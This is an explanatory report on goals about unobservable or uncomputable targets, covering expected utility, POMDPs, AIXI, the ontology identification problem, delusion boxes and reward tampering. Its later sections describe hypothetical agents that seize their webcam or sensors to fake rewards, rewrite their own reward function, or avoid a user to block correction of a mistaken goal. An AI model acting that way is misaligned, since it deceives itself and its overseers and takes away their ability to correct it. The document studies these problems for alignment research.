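# Goals about things an agent cannot compute or observe directly

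## What it means to have a goal one cannot check

People often want things they will never be able to confirm they got. A donor to a water charity wants strangers to be healthy but will never meet them. Someone who makes a will wants the heirs to do well after his or her death. Similarly, an engineer can build or train a program to bring about a state of affairs that none of its sensors detect. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well, and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical scores, offer two ways to describe such goals. These goals also matter to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because much of what people want from AI is hard to check.

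John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives an example. A customer pays a company to engrave their name on a plaque, attach it to a spacecraft and send the spacecraft out of the solar system. If a technician took the plaque off an hour before launch, the customer would probably never find out, but would still have lost what they paid for. In this report, a goal's target is the outcome the goal is really about. The customer's target is a fact about the spacecraft, which is different from their confidence in that fact, however firm.

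### Utility, probability and hidden variables

The customer can still choose sensibly, and decision theory has a standard account of how. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each way the world could be, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. The agent does not know which of these possibilities is the real one, so it averages the numbers, weighting each possibility by its probability. The result is the expected utility of an action:

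$$EU(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid o,a)\,U(s,a)$$

Here *a* is the action, *s* runs over the possible states of the world, and *o* is everything the agent has observed so far. The agent picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose the customer values having the name aboard at 100 and each unit of money at 1. A careful company charges 20 and gets the name onto the spacecraft 80% of the time, while a cheap one charges 5 and succeeds half the time. The expected utility is 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 with the careful company and 0.5 × 100 − 5 = 45 with the cheap one, so the customer should hire the careful one. Their actual utility will then be either 80 or −20. They may never learn which, but this doesn't affect the calculation, which uses only what they know when they choose.

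According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, though it faces challenges from infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Those disputes are about how to weigh outcomes, and they arise equally whether or not the agent will see the outcomes.

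The probabilities come from the agent's world model, an internal account of what exists and how it changes, which the agent uses to predict what it will observe. Some quantities in a world model are observables, which the agent receives directly as input, and others are latent variables, which it infers. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth stresses how little of what people care about is observable in this sense. Eyes take in light, from which the brain infers that there are trees, cars and other people. Even a perfect reasoner could not recover the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. A friend's happiness is also a latent variable, and is less closely tied to what we see, because the same smile can go with very different feelings.

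According to *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan, 2023), it is useful for an agent to model variables it never observes because they often simplify its description of the world, which allows better predictions and therefore better control. For example, an agent that infers "there is a tree over there" can predict many separate glimpses of the tree. A utility function can then take these latent variables as inputs, and Wentworth argues that human values mostly work this way.

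### Acting on a hidden state

In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that scores the agent's behaviour at each step. The agent's task is to maximise the total reward over the long run, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the simplest models, the agent sees the complete state of the world at every step. When it sees only part of the state, the standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

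*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by six components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, the reward for taking each action in each state, a set of possible observations, and the probability of each observation given the action and the state it led to. The reward depends on the true state, and the definition does not require the reward to be among the observations. In many reinforcement learning set-ups, including the one Ahilan starts from, the agent receives the reward as an input, but this is an extra assumption.

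In their small example, an agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. There are two hidden states, one for each door the tiger could be behind. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. At the start each side is equally likely, so opening a door at random gives an average reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, which is much worse than the −1 for listening.

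What the agent carries from step to step is a belief state, a probability for each possible state of the world. After action *a* and observation *o*, it replaces its old belief *b* with a new one:

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum in the numerator predicts where the world will be after the action, with *T* as the probability of moving from *s* to *s′*. The factor *O* is the probability of making this observation if the world is now in state *s′*. The denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Listening does not move the tiger, so in this case the sum is just the old belief. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, then

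$$b'(\text{left})=\frac{0.85\times 0.5}{0.85\times 0.5+0.15\times 0.5}=0.85$$

The tiger is now probably on the left, but the agent should listen again before opening a door. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, while listening has a reward of −1. An agent that tracked only the most probable state would open the right-hand door, which is why the belief state has to hold the whole set of probabilities. If the second sound also comes from the left, the same formula raises the probability that the tiger is there to about 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door rises to about 6.7. If the second sound comes from the right, the probability returns to 0.5.

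When the agent can go on indefinitely, the best policy Kaelbling and colleagues found is to keep listening until it has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other. When they cut the accuracy of listening to 65%, the required lead grew to five. The agent never becomes certain in either case, but acts once its remaining doubt is small enough to accept.

The spacecraft fits the same model, except that after launch every observation the customer could make is equally likely whether or not the plaque is aboard. The observation probabilities therefore cancel out of the update, and the customer's belief stays at 0.8 for good. The goal is still well defined, even though the customer can no longer learn more about whether it has been met.

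### Three obstacles

Wentworth's list of difficulties contains three that are easy to run together, and they call for different remedies.

The target may be unobservable, as it is for the spacecraft. Wentworth also gives the example of hoping that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily somewhere. Better instruments or more witnesses help with some of these targets. For others, the evidence no longer exists or never did, and the agent has to rely on probabilities.

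The target may also require too much computation, or be impossible to compute. Suppose an engineer wants a long computer program never to return a wrong answer. The engineer can read every line, and the text of the program already determines whether it is correct, so no observation is missing. But the engineer doesn't have time to work through all the possible inputs, and no general procedure can always determine whether a program is correct. Caring about people raises the same difficulty in a milder form. A person can value the happiness of strangers they have never thought about, so their utility function has more inputs than they could ever list or add up. They can still choose, because they only need to compare the options, not calculate the total. POMDPs have this problem too. Ahilan notes that keeping an exact belief state is computationally intractable for any problem of reasonable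 size, so real agents approximate.

Finally, the target may not correspond to anything that exists. Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just wants to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, neither more evidence nor more computation can establish how they feel. The problem is in the person's ontology, the set of things and properties used in their world model. It becomes pressing when someone else, or an AI system with a different ontology, tries to act on that person's behalf.

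A single goal can face all three obstacles at once. Someone who wants everybody alive to be happy cannot directly observe how other people feel and could not add up the happiness of billions of people. They may also find that "happiness" does not refer to any single thing in the brain.

### Wanting something and wanting to believe it

A natural objection is that an agent can act only on what is in its head, so what it wants must be in its head too. On this view, the customer wants the belief that the name is aboard, since that belief is all they will ever have.

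*The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) tells the story of a robot that gathers stamps. Some philosophers discover that the robot knows its inventory only through sensors and an internal model, and they conclude that it must be maximizing a stamp counter in its memory. Soares replies that this does not follow. The robot's program may build a model of the world, predict how many stamps would be in the inventory after each available action, and output the action with the highest prediction. Although the model is inside the robot, its predictions are about the inventory. A different robot could predict the future value of the counter and pick the action that makes it highest. If someone offered to write an enormous number into the counter without adding any stamps, this robot would accept, but the stamp collector would have no reason to because it would predict no gain in stamps.

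The story establishes that both kinds of agent are possible, which is enough to defeat the objection. It leaves open which kind a given person or AI system is, and under ordinary conditions that is hard to tell. Kaelbling and colleagues come across the reason while solving POMDPs. They convert the problem into one in which the belief state plays the part of the state, and the reward for a belief is the average of the true rewards under that belief:

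$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_{s}b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

They note that this looks odd, because the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing that things are going well. This is harmless in their setting because they assume the agent's model of the world and of its own observations is correct. Its beliefs then match the real frequencies, so the reward for believing equals the true expected reward.

An agent with a correct model also cannot expect to raise its confidence just by gathering evidence. In the tiger problem, the first listen is equally likely to move the agent's belief to 0.85 or 0.15, which averages to the 0.5 it started with. The same holds for any observation that has not been tampered with. The customer can expect to become more confident that the name is aboard only by making it more likely to be aboard, so the two goals lead to the same actions.

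Faked evidence breaks the link. Suppose the careful company, with its 80% success rate, sells two extras at the same price. One is an inspection before launch, which raises the chance that the name is aboard to 95%. The other is a photograph of a plaque bearing the customer's name, which the company sends to everyone who orders it, whatever is really on the spacecraft. Suppose also that the customer will have forgotten about this arrangement by the time the photograph arrives and will take it for a genuine one, of a kind that shows the name 99% of the time when it is there and 1% of the time when it is not. Their belief will then be

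$$\frac{0.99\times 0.8}{0.99\times 0.8+0.01\times 0.2}\approx 0.997$$

A customer who wants the name aboard buys the inspection, comparing 0.95 with 0.80 because the photograph changes nothing on the spacecraft. A customer who wants to be confident that the name is aboard compares 0.95 with 0.997 and buys the photograph. Both know what they are buying and maximize expected utility correctly. They differ only in whether their utility function takes as input the plaque or their own future state of mind.

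This example depends on the customer forgetting the arrangement. A customer who remembered it would know that the photograph was certain to arrive whether or not the name was aboard. Their confidence would stay at 0.8, and even the customer who cared only about confidence would choose the inspection. The goal of having something and the goal of having it believed favor different choices when an agent can arrange for its later self, or whoever is judging its work, to misread the evidence. The customer who wants the name aboard has a further reason to refuse the photograph if it would arrive before launch, since a mistaken confidence of 0.997 would make them less likely to ask for a check while the plaque could still be fixed.

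## Choosing between actions without computing the whole goal

An agent that maximizes expected utility needs to know which of its actions scores highest, but not what that score is. The spacecraft customer could ignore this distinction because they had only two outcomes to weigh and could work out every total. Someone who cares about everybody alive will never work out the total for even one action, so they need a way to choose that takes less computation.

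### Comparing differences

Suppose a doctor's utility function is the sum of the well-being of each of eight billion people. The doctor has one patient and two treatments, which cost the same and make no difference to anybody else. Treatment A has a 70% chance of bringing the patient's well-being to 10 and otherwise leaves it at 0. Treatment B brings it to 6 for certain. If the patient is person 1, the difference in expected utility is

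$$EU(A)-EU(B)=\big(E[u_1\mid A]-E[u_1\mid B]\big)+\sum_{i=2}^{8\times 10^{9}}\big(E[u_i\mid A]-E[u_i\mid B]\big)$$

Every term in the long sum is zero, so the difference is 7 − 6 = 1 and the doctor should choose A. The doctor can decide this without knowing whether the total is ten billion or fifty billion. They also don't need to know how one person's well-being is correlated with another's, since the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. They only need to know that, for each of the other people, expected well-being is the same under A as under B.

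Wentworth and David Lorell call this lazy utility maximization in *how we picture bayesian agents* (2024). In their example, someone choosing between lamb karahi and a burrito for lunch also cares about their father's collection of old milk bottles. They expect the bottles to be the same after either lunch, so they never have to think about them. Wentworth and Lorell expect the effects of most choices to fade quickly as the agent traces them through its world model.

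They also describe how an agent can compute less by storing the value of intermediate goals, such as having money, instead of working out each time what the money would be good for. But the stored values may contradict each other or the utility function they came from. The agent can detect some of these conflicts by checking whether the value stored for one step fits the values stored for the steps that follow it, although resolving the conflicts may take a lot of thought.

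The difference between two outcomes can be well defined even when their totals are not. If infinitely many people each have a well-being of 1, the sum is infinite whichever treatment the doctor picks, so comparing totals cannot distinguish the treatments. Subtracting person by person still gives 1 for the patient and 0 for everybody else. Meacham's *Too Much of a Good Thing* proposes modifying expected utility theory along these lines for decisions with infinitely many contributions to utility, an approach called "direct difference taking".

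### Lazy world models

To know that the other terms stay the same, the agent needs a world model that covers them. This model cannot be a full copy of the world, because the agent is part of the world and a full copy would have to include every detail of the agent. *Embedded World-Models* (2018) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that the agent's model of itself would then have to be as big as the whole agent.

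A programming technique called lazy evaluation helps here. A lazy program describes a value by a rule for producing it, and computes only the parts needed for other calculations. In the programming language Haskell, a line or two of code can define an infinite list, which takes up little memory because the computer generates each element only when it is needed. Wentworth and Lorell picture world models in the same way. A small program that refers to itself can represent an infinitely large network of causes and effects, as long as the same patterns keep recurring in the network.

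Pfeffer, Ruttenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Lazy Factored Inference for Functional Probabilistic Programming*, show how to answer questions with such a model. In their running example, a generator builds a random list one symbol at a time. At each step there is a 50% chance that the list ends, a 30% chance that it gains an "a" and a 20% chance that it gains a "b". The question is whether the list contains a "b". There is no limit on how long the list can be, but after a few steps most of the probability has gone to lists that have already ended or already contain a "b". What remains is the chance that every symbol so far was an "a", in which case the answer is still open. Counting the open cases as "no" gives a lower bound on the probability, and counting them as "yes" gives an upper bound:

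| Steps expanded | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| 3 | 0.278 | 0.305 |
| 5 | 0.285 | 0.287 |

The exact probability that the list contains a "b" is 2/7, or about 0.286, but an agent may be able to act long before it has computed this. Suppose a bet pays 3 if the list contains a "b" and costs 1 if it does not. The bet is worth taking if the probability is above 0.25. After two steps the lower bound is already 0.26, so the agent can accept the bet and stop calculating.

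In a harder test, Pfeffer and colleagues modelled a hidden state that moves up and down among 15 positions with no time limit. Given ten noisy observations, their program computed upper and lower bounds on the probability that the state would reach the top before the bottom. The bounds were within 0.0072 of each other in less than a second. A standard random-sampling method still had an error of 0.047 after about an hour.

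*LazyHMC* (Crăciun, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a cancellation much like the doctor's to draw samples from models with infinitely many hidden quantities, such as a random walk that never ends. The method proposes a change to the hidden quantities, then accepts or rejects it according to a ratio that compares the new version with the old. In principle, the ratio has a factor for every quantity, but the factors for quantities that the program never had to evaluate cancel, which leaves a finite calculation.

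Lazy evaluation does not make every question easy to answer, however. Pfeffer and colleagues give the example of an infinite chain of true-or-false variables, each copying the one before it. However far the program expands this chain, it never reaches a starting value, so the bounds stay at 0 and 1. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that an agent with limited computing power may also need extensive computation to predict what an action will do, even when a few lines describe the whole environment.

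### When the other terms do not cancel

The doctor's shortcut relied on the assumption that the treatment affected only one person. Many actions affect a great many people very slightly, and these effects can add up. An action that lowers the well-being of each of eight billion people by a billionth of a unit lowers total well-being by 8 units, eight times the difference between the doctor's two treatments. An agent that rounded such small effects down to zero would miss this loss. It would do better to treat the population as a single group and multiply the average effect by the number of people.

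This doesn't work when an action's effects on different people depend on each other. How much a vaccine protects one person depends on how many others take it, so a health official cannot work out the benefit to each person separately. The utility function can cause the same problem. If the doctor also dislikes inequality, the value of helping the patient depends on how well off everybody else is, so the calculation has to include the other eight billion people again.

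A more radical worry is that almost nothing stays the same. *The Cluelessness Objection*, an essay on utilitarian ethics, considers someone deciding whether to drive on a given day. The decision speeds up or delays many other journeys by a few seconds. Eventually these changes shift the moment at which some couple conceives, so a different child is born and goes on to make different choices. The doctor's choice of treatment presumably has similar effects.

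The subtraction can still work, because only the *expected* terms have to match. A driver who has no reason to think that the new child will do more good than the other would have done can set the expected difference to zero, even though the real difference may be enormous. This reply is much weaker when the agent has reasons on both sides and cannot say how strong they are, as with the effect of a new law on the next century. The agent then has no good argument for setting the expected difference to zero and no practical way to calculate it.

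### Utilities that no program can compute

Adding up a total over eight billion people is impractical, but a large enough computer could do it if it had the data. Some utility functions can't be calculated by any computer. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, discusses them in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), where he argues against a view he calls reductive utility. This view holds that a rational agent's preferences are a function from complete physical descriptions of the universe to numbers, and that a computer program could calculate this function.

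His definition of "computable" is as follows. Write a complete description of a world as an infinite string *ω* of ones and zeros, each recording whether some basic statement is true. A utility function *U* is computable if there is a program *F* that takes any such string and any margin of error *ε* greater than zero, and always halts with a number that satisfies

$$|F(\varepsilon,\omega)-U(\omega)|\le\varepsilon$$

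This has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Since the program halts, it has read only finitely many digits, say the first *n*. Any other world *ω′* with the same first *n* digits would have led it through the same steps to the same answer. That answer is within *ε* of both utilities, so

$$|U(\omega)-U(\omega')|\le 2\varepsilon$$

For any margin, however small, there is a point in the string after which nothing can change the utility by more than that margin. Mathematicians call this property continuity. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) builds continuity into its definition of a computable utility function, which requires that a program can derive upper and lower bounds on the utility from longer and longer opening stretches of the string, and that these bounds converge to the true value.

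Some goals about an endless future pass this test. Suppose each day is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent gives the first day a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. After the program has read ten days, the remaining days can add at most 1/1024 to the total.

Demski gives an example of a utility function that is easy to state but that no program can compute. An agent has a button. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. The string records a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that reads a 1 can stop and output 10. If the string is all zeros and the margin is 1, the program has to halt with an answer between −11 and −9 after reading some finite number of zeros. But it would give the same answer in a world whose string begins with that many zeros and then has a 1, where the utility is 10. The bounds on the utility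 stay at −10 and 10 for as long as the zeros continue, much as they stayed at 0 and 1 in the infinite chain.

### Expectations without complete worlds

Demski drops the requirement that an agent be able to evaluate a complete world. He uses the Jeffrey-Bolker framework, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It assigns both probabilities and utilities directly to propositions, such as "I press the button today". The utility of a proposition is the utility the agent expects if that proposition is true. A complete world would be a proposition that settles every question, and the framework does not require such propositions to exist.

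The agent is not free to pick these numbers one at a time, because they have to fit together. For any propositions *E* and *A*,

$$U(E)=\frac{U(E\wedge A)\,P(E\wedge A)+U(E\wedge\neg A)\,P(E\wedge\neg A)}{P(E)}$$

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The value of *E* must be the weighted average of its value with *A* and its value without *A*. In the usual approach, the agent starts from the utilities of worlds and derives everything else by averaging. In the Jeffrey-Bolker framework the averages are the starting point.

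The agent can then evaluate the button without examining an infinite string. Demski supposes that the agent gives a probability of 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, 1/16 to the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. The expected utility at the start is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. After *n* days without a press, the probability that the agent will ever press it is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). This is 1/3 after one day and 1/5 after two, so the expected utility falls to about −3.3 and then to −6. These values satisfy the rule. For example, before the first day there is a 1/4 chance of a press, worth 10, and a 3/4 chance of no press, worth about −3.3, which average to 0. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent presses it immediately.

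Demski favors a position that goes further. It uses logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and for improving those probabilities over time. The agent may revise its expectations however it likes, as long as nobody can too easily exploit them with a set of bets that is sure to lose it money. Utility is then an uncertain quantity that the agent keeps estimating, like a distant digit of π, rather than a function.

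Such an agent still presses the button in the simple case, where waiting has no benefit. But Demski admits that if waiting does have a benefit, the agent could procrastinate forever. Each day, it might wait to collect the benefit, believing that it will press the button eventually. Logical induction doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't guarantee that beliefs converge on the truth for questions no program can settle, such as whether a given program ever halts or whether an agent ever stops procrastinating. However long the agent has waited, nothing it has seen contradicts its belief that it will press the button some day. Demski regards this as an alignment problem, since the people who built the system might object strongly, and he leaves open how they could give it feedback that prevents the mistake.

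### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, reviewed Demski's essay and found the case for abandoning utility functions weak. One of her objections is that moving to propositions does not reliably remove the uncomputability. Demski's expected utilities were easy to calculate because he chose convenient probabilities for the day the button is pressed. Kosoy instead supposes that at the beginning of time somebody picks a computer program at random, by flipping a coin for each digit of its code, and that the button is pressed on day *n* if the program halts after exactly *n* steps. Running the program for *n* steps is enough to find out whether the button is pressed on day *n*. But the probability that the button is *ever* pressed is the probability that a random program halts, a number called Chaitin's constant, or Ω, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy.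 The expected utility is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, so no program can compute that to arbitrary accuracy either.

An agent in this position can still make some choices. If it can press the button itself today, it should, because Ω is less than 1, so 20Ω − 10 is less than 10. It can also run more and more programs in parallel and add up the probabilities of those that have halted to get a rising lower bound on Ω. But if someone offers a fixed sum in place of the gamble, no program can decide correctly for every possible sum whether to accept, because such a program could be used to compute Ω to any precision. Comparing options is easier than evaluating each one only when the difference between them is easier to compute than their totals.

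Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utilities. She is wary of generalizing for its own sake, and argues that researchers do not yet thoroughly understand rational agents whose utility functions *are* computable. But ordinary wishes do seem to contain words like "never" and "eventually". If someone wants a species never to die out, no finite stretch of history can show that the goal has been fulfilled. A computable function can still capture what this person wants if they really care about each further century of survival, with the far future counting for less and less, but not if extinction would be equally bad whenever it happened.

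Kosoy's remaining objection is to Demski's other reason for the change, that an agent's ontology may shift as it learns more physics. She agrees that this problem is real but says that Jeffrey-Bolker offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions, explain how observations change their values, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. She thinks Demski hopes to get all this from logical induction but has not shown that he can. She says her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, handles changes of ontology while keeping utility functions, though it has limitations of its own.

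### Results for universal agents

Researchers have studied the same questions in AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses actions to maximize its expected reward. Nobody can build it because it requires unlimited computing power, but researchers can use it to prove results about the goals a very general agent could have.

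In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment that fits its data. He proved that if these probabilities do not shrink too fast, a computable utility function yields well-defined expected utilities only if it is bounded, meaning that it stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. Short programs can produce enormous numbers, so when utility is unbounded, the possible utilities grow faster than the probabilities fall as the agent considers longer programs, and the sum that defines expected utility does not converge.

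In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's reward with a utility function over the whole history of its actions and observations. They prove that a best policy exists whenever this function is continuous. To show why continuity matters, they describe an agent that gets a utility of 1 − 1/*t* if it first acts at time *t*, and 0 if it never acts. Acting at time 2 gives 0.5, and acting at time 10 gives 0.9. The agent should act at some point, but whenever it does, waiting one more step would have been better. So no best policy exists, and more computing power would not help.

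Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to treat environments that stop. Some of the programs AIXI considers predict the next few observations and then produce nothing more, and no algorithm can filter them out in advance. Stopping can mean that the agent dies, or that it does not know what comes next, in which case Wyeth and Hutter have it assume the worst continuation. The two interpretations can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky action gives 2 but carries a 50% chance each time that everything stops. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. If stopping means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the agent assumes it will get the smallest possible reward, 1, at every remaining step, which raises the value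 of the risky policy to 4/3 and makes it the better choice.

Their main computability result uses the second interpretation. If the utility function is continuous and never negative, and a program can approximate both it and the agent's beliefs from below, then a program can also approximate the expected utility of the best policy from below. The estimates rise towards the right value, as they did for Chaitin's constant, but the program can never determine how close they are. Under the death interpretation this can fail, for example when some rewards are negative.

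The theorem does not settle the argument between Demski and Kosoy because it does not cover the button example. A program can approximate the utility function in that example from below by outputting −10 until the button is pressed, but the function is not continuous. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and say they intend to study utility functions that are harder to compute.

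An agent can be unable to score every possible plan even when its goal is continuous and its world is very simple. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) constructs a pair of simple, fully predictable worlds and considers every policy that a program can carry out. For a broad class of objectives, no single algorithm can compute the value of every such policy to any desired accuracy. An algorithm may still be able to compute rising lower bounds on a policy's value, as with Chaitin's constant. An agent can also avoid the difficulty by considering only policies it knows how to evaluate, but it may then miss the best one.

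## Defining a goal over the world instead of the senses

Nobody knows how to give AIXI the goal of making as much diamond as possible, even though AIXI has unlimited computing power. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses this example in its entry *Ontology identification problem* because diamond seems easy to define. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The hard part is connecting this definition to anything in AIXI's world model.

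### Why AIXI's goals are about its inputs

At each step, AIXI outputs an action and receives an input, which includes a reward. Its hypotheses about the world are programs that predict its inputs from its actions. Hutter explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that AIXI assumes only that its inputs come from some computable distribution. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all these programs using AIXI's weights.

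This lack of assumptions makes diamonds hard to specify. Two programs can predict the same inputs but work in completely different ways. One might simulate every atom in the room. In an example from Arbital, another simulates a universe in which an advanced civilization evolves, then gets that civilization to predict AIXI's inputs. There is no general rule for reading the number of diamonds out of an arbitrary program. Only the actions and the predicted inputs mean the same thing in every hypothesis, so AIXI's goals have to be stated in terms of those, as do Wyeth and Hutter's more general utility functions.

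A designer might try to get around this by giving AIXI a webcam and asking for pictures of diamonds. AIXI could make diamonds and put them in front of the lens, but a screen showing pictures of them would take less effort and could show more diamonds. According to Arbital, AIXI would probably build a device that takes over the webcam and feeds it these pictures. Making AIXI more intelligent would only make it better at finding such shortcuts.

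### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau study this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device called a delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box on its way from the environment. At first the box changes nothing, but at every step the agent can send it a new program for rewriting the observations.

They begin with a reinforcement-learning agent whose reward is part of its observations and lies between 0 and 1. It can program the box to output a reward of 1 forever. Suppose it gives probability *p* to the box existing and expects an average reward of *r* if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *p*, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent gets full reward when there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

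$$p>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If *r* is 0.5, it needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists, and it can become surer than that by exploring.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. One has the goal of receiving a certain sequence of observations, so it programs the box to produce the shortest sequence that achieves this goal. The other tries to predict its observations, so it uses the box to make them trivially predictable. Both agents stop observing the world, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and leave its other observations intact.

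The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It avoids constant use of the box because it learns little from a program it wrote itself. But this only helps designers who want an agent to learn for its own sake, so a designer who wants diamonds needs a different remedy.

### Computing utility from an inferred world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, bases goals about the world on how people think about things they cannot see. He cares whether his dogs are happy. While writing, he could neither see nor hear them, but from a mental model built on earlier observations, he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them to be reasonably happy. He suggests that an agent should likewise build a model from its observations, then use that model to work out its utility.

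In the first step, the agent looks for the program *q* that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations:

$$q_0=\arg\max_q\;P(h\mid q)\,2^{-|q|}$$

*P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the program would have produced those observations, and |*q*| is its length in bits. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 gives this sequence a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that treats each observation as a fair coin flip gives it 0.125. If the coin program is even one bit shorter, it gets more weight overall, because each bit saved doubles a program's weight. After a hundred observations, eighty of them 1s, the first program's better fit would make up for about 28 bits of extra length.

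The second step uses the hidden states of the chosen program. Writing *z* for a possible sequence of these states, the utility of the history is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

This is the same kind of average as the reward for a belief in a POMDP. It assigns a number to each history, so a goal about the world can be expressed as a function of histories, provided the agent has a model in which the relevant part of the world can be found. The history has to include the agent's actions, because if the webcam shows a thousand diamonds, the agent can infer very different things depending on whether it has just put a screen in front of the lens.

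Hibbard tests the idea in a small world with three true-or-false variables. The agent can see two of them, and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The hidden variable always has the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can always guess correctly. The agent also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite both observations. But the visible variable that determines the hidden one follows a fixed rule only 99% of the time, and otherwise takes the opposite value. If the agent overwrote its observations, it would have to rely on the rule, and its guesses would gradually become no better than chance as the exceptions accumulated. It therefore leaves its observations alone.

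In a second example, the agent has to predict a variable it can see. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then changes at random, so an agent that watches predicts three of every four steps correctly and the other correctly half the time, for an average of 0.875. Blinding itself would cut this to 0.5. The agent avoids doing so because its goal refers to the variable in its model, not to the observation.

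These two agents need accurate observations because they score by guessing. An agent that wanted diamonds would have a simpler reason to leave the webcam alone. Like the stamp collector, it would predict no gain from faking the evidence. Hibbard admits that in a fully predictable world, an agent that had already learned the rules would no longer value observing. He also argues from examples rather than proving that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion.

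### Finding the object in a learned model

Hibbard's agent has to learn its model of the environment, so its designers write the goal before they know what the model will contain. They can only supply a description, which the agent tries to match to something in the model after its initial training. In a game like chess, the designers know the whole environment in advance and can refer to its parts directly. If they know nothing about the environment, Hibbard thinks they cannot define such a goal at all. The physical world falls between these two cases because designers know part of it in advance.

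The description has to match exactly one thing. In the first example, it is "the environment variable that is not observed". This would match nothing if the agent could see every variable, and it would be ambiguous if two were hidden. A more realistic goal, such as keeping a man named John Smith healthy, requires the agent to recognize both the man and his health. If the agent finds no match, it can fail or keep exploring to look for one.

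The model must also be searchable. Arbital suggests restricting the agent's hypotheses to a language that describes causes, such as networks in which each variable depends on a few others. A designer could then search for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, or for things bound to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. The search may still fail if the best network simulates some other program, because the diamonds will be hidden inside that program.

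Finally, the model has to be right about the object. On the web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. Defining utility over a model removes one reason for an agent to deceive itself, but it does not correct honest mistakes.

### Changing the reward function or its inputs

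A delusion box changes what the agent observes. An agent might instead change the program that turns observations into rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats these as separate problems because solving one does not solve the other.

They illustrate reward-function tampering with a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function starts out wrong and rewards rocks instead. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. On two other squares, the agent can switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1 itself. What it does depends on how it plans:

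| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| It maximizes future reward, whatever function produces it | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| It judges the future by its current function and takes into account that a new function would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| It judges the future by its current function and ignores the effect of later changes | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
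| It tries to learn the function the user intended and trusts the user's correction | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The second and third agents both use what Everitt and colleagues call current-reward-function optimization. Neither gains by setting the reward for rocks and diamonds to +1, because each judges that plan by its current reward function. But the second agent also protects a mistaken function from correction, while the third does not, although its plans ignore that its goal may change. Which agent is better depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

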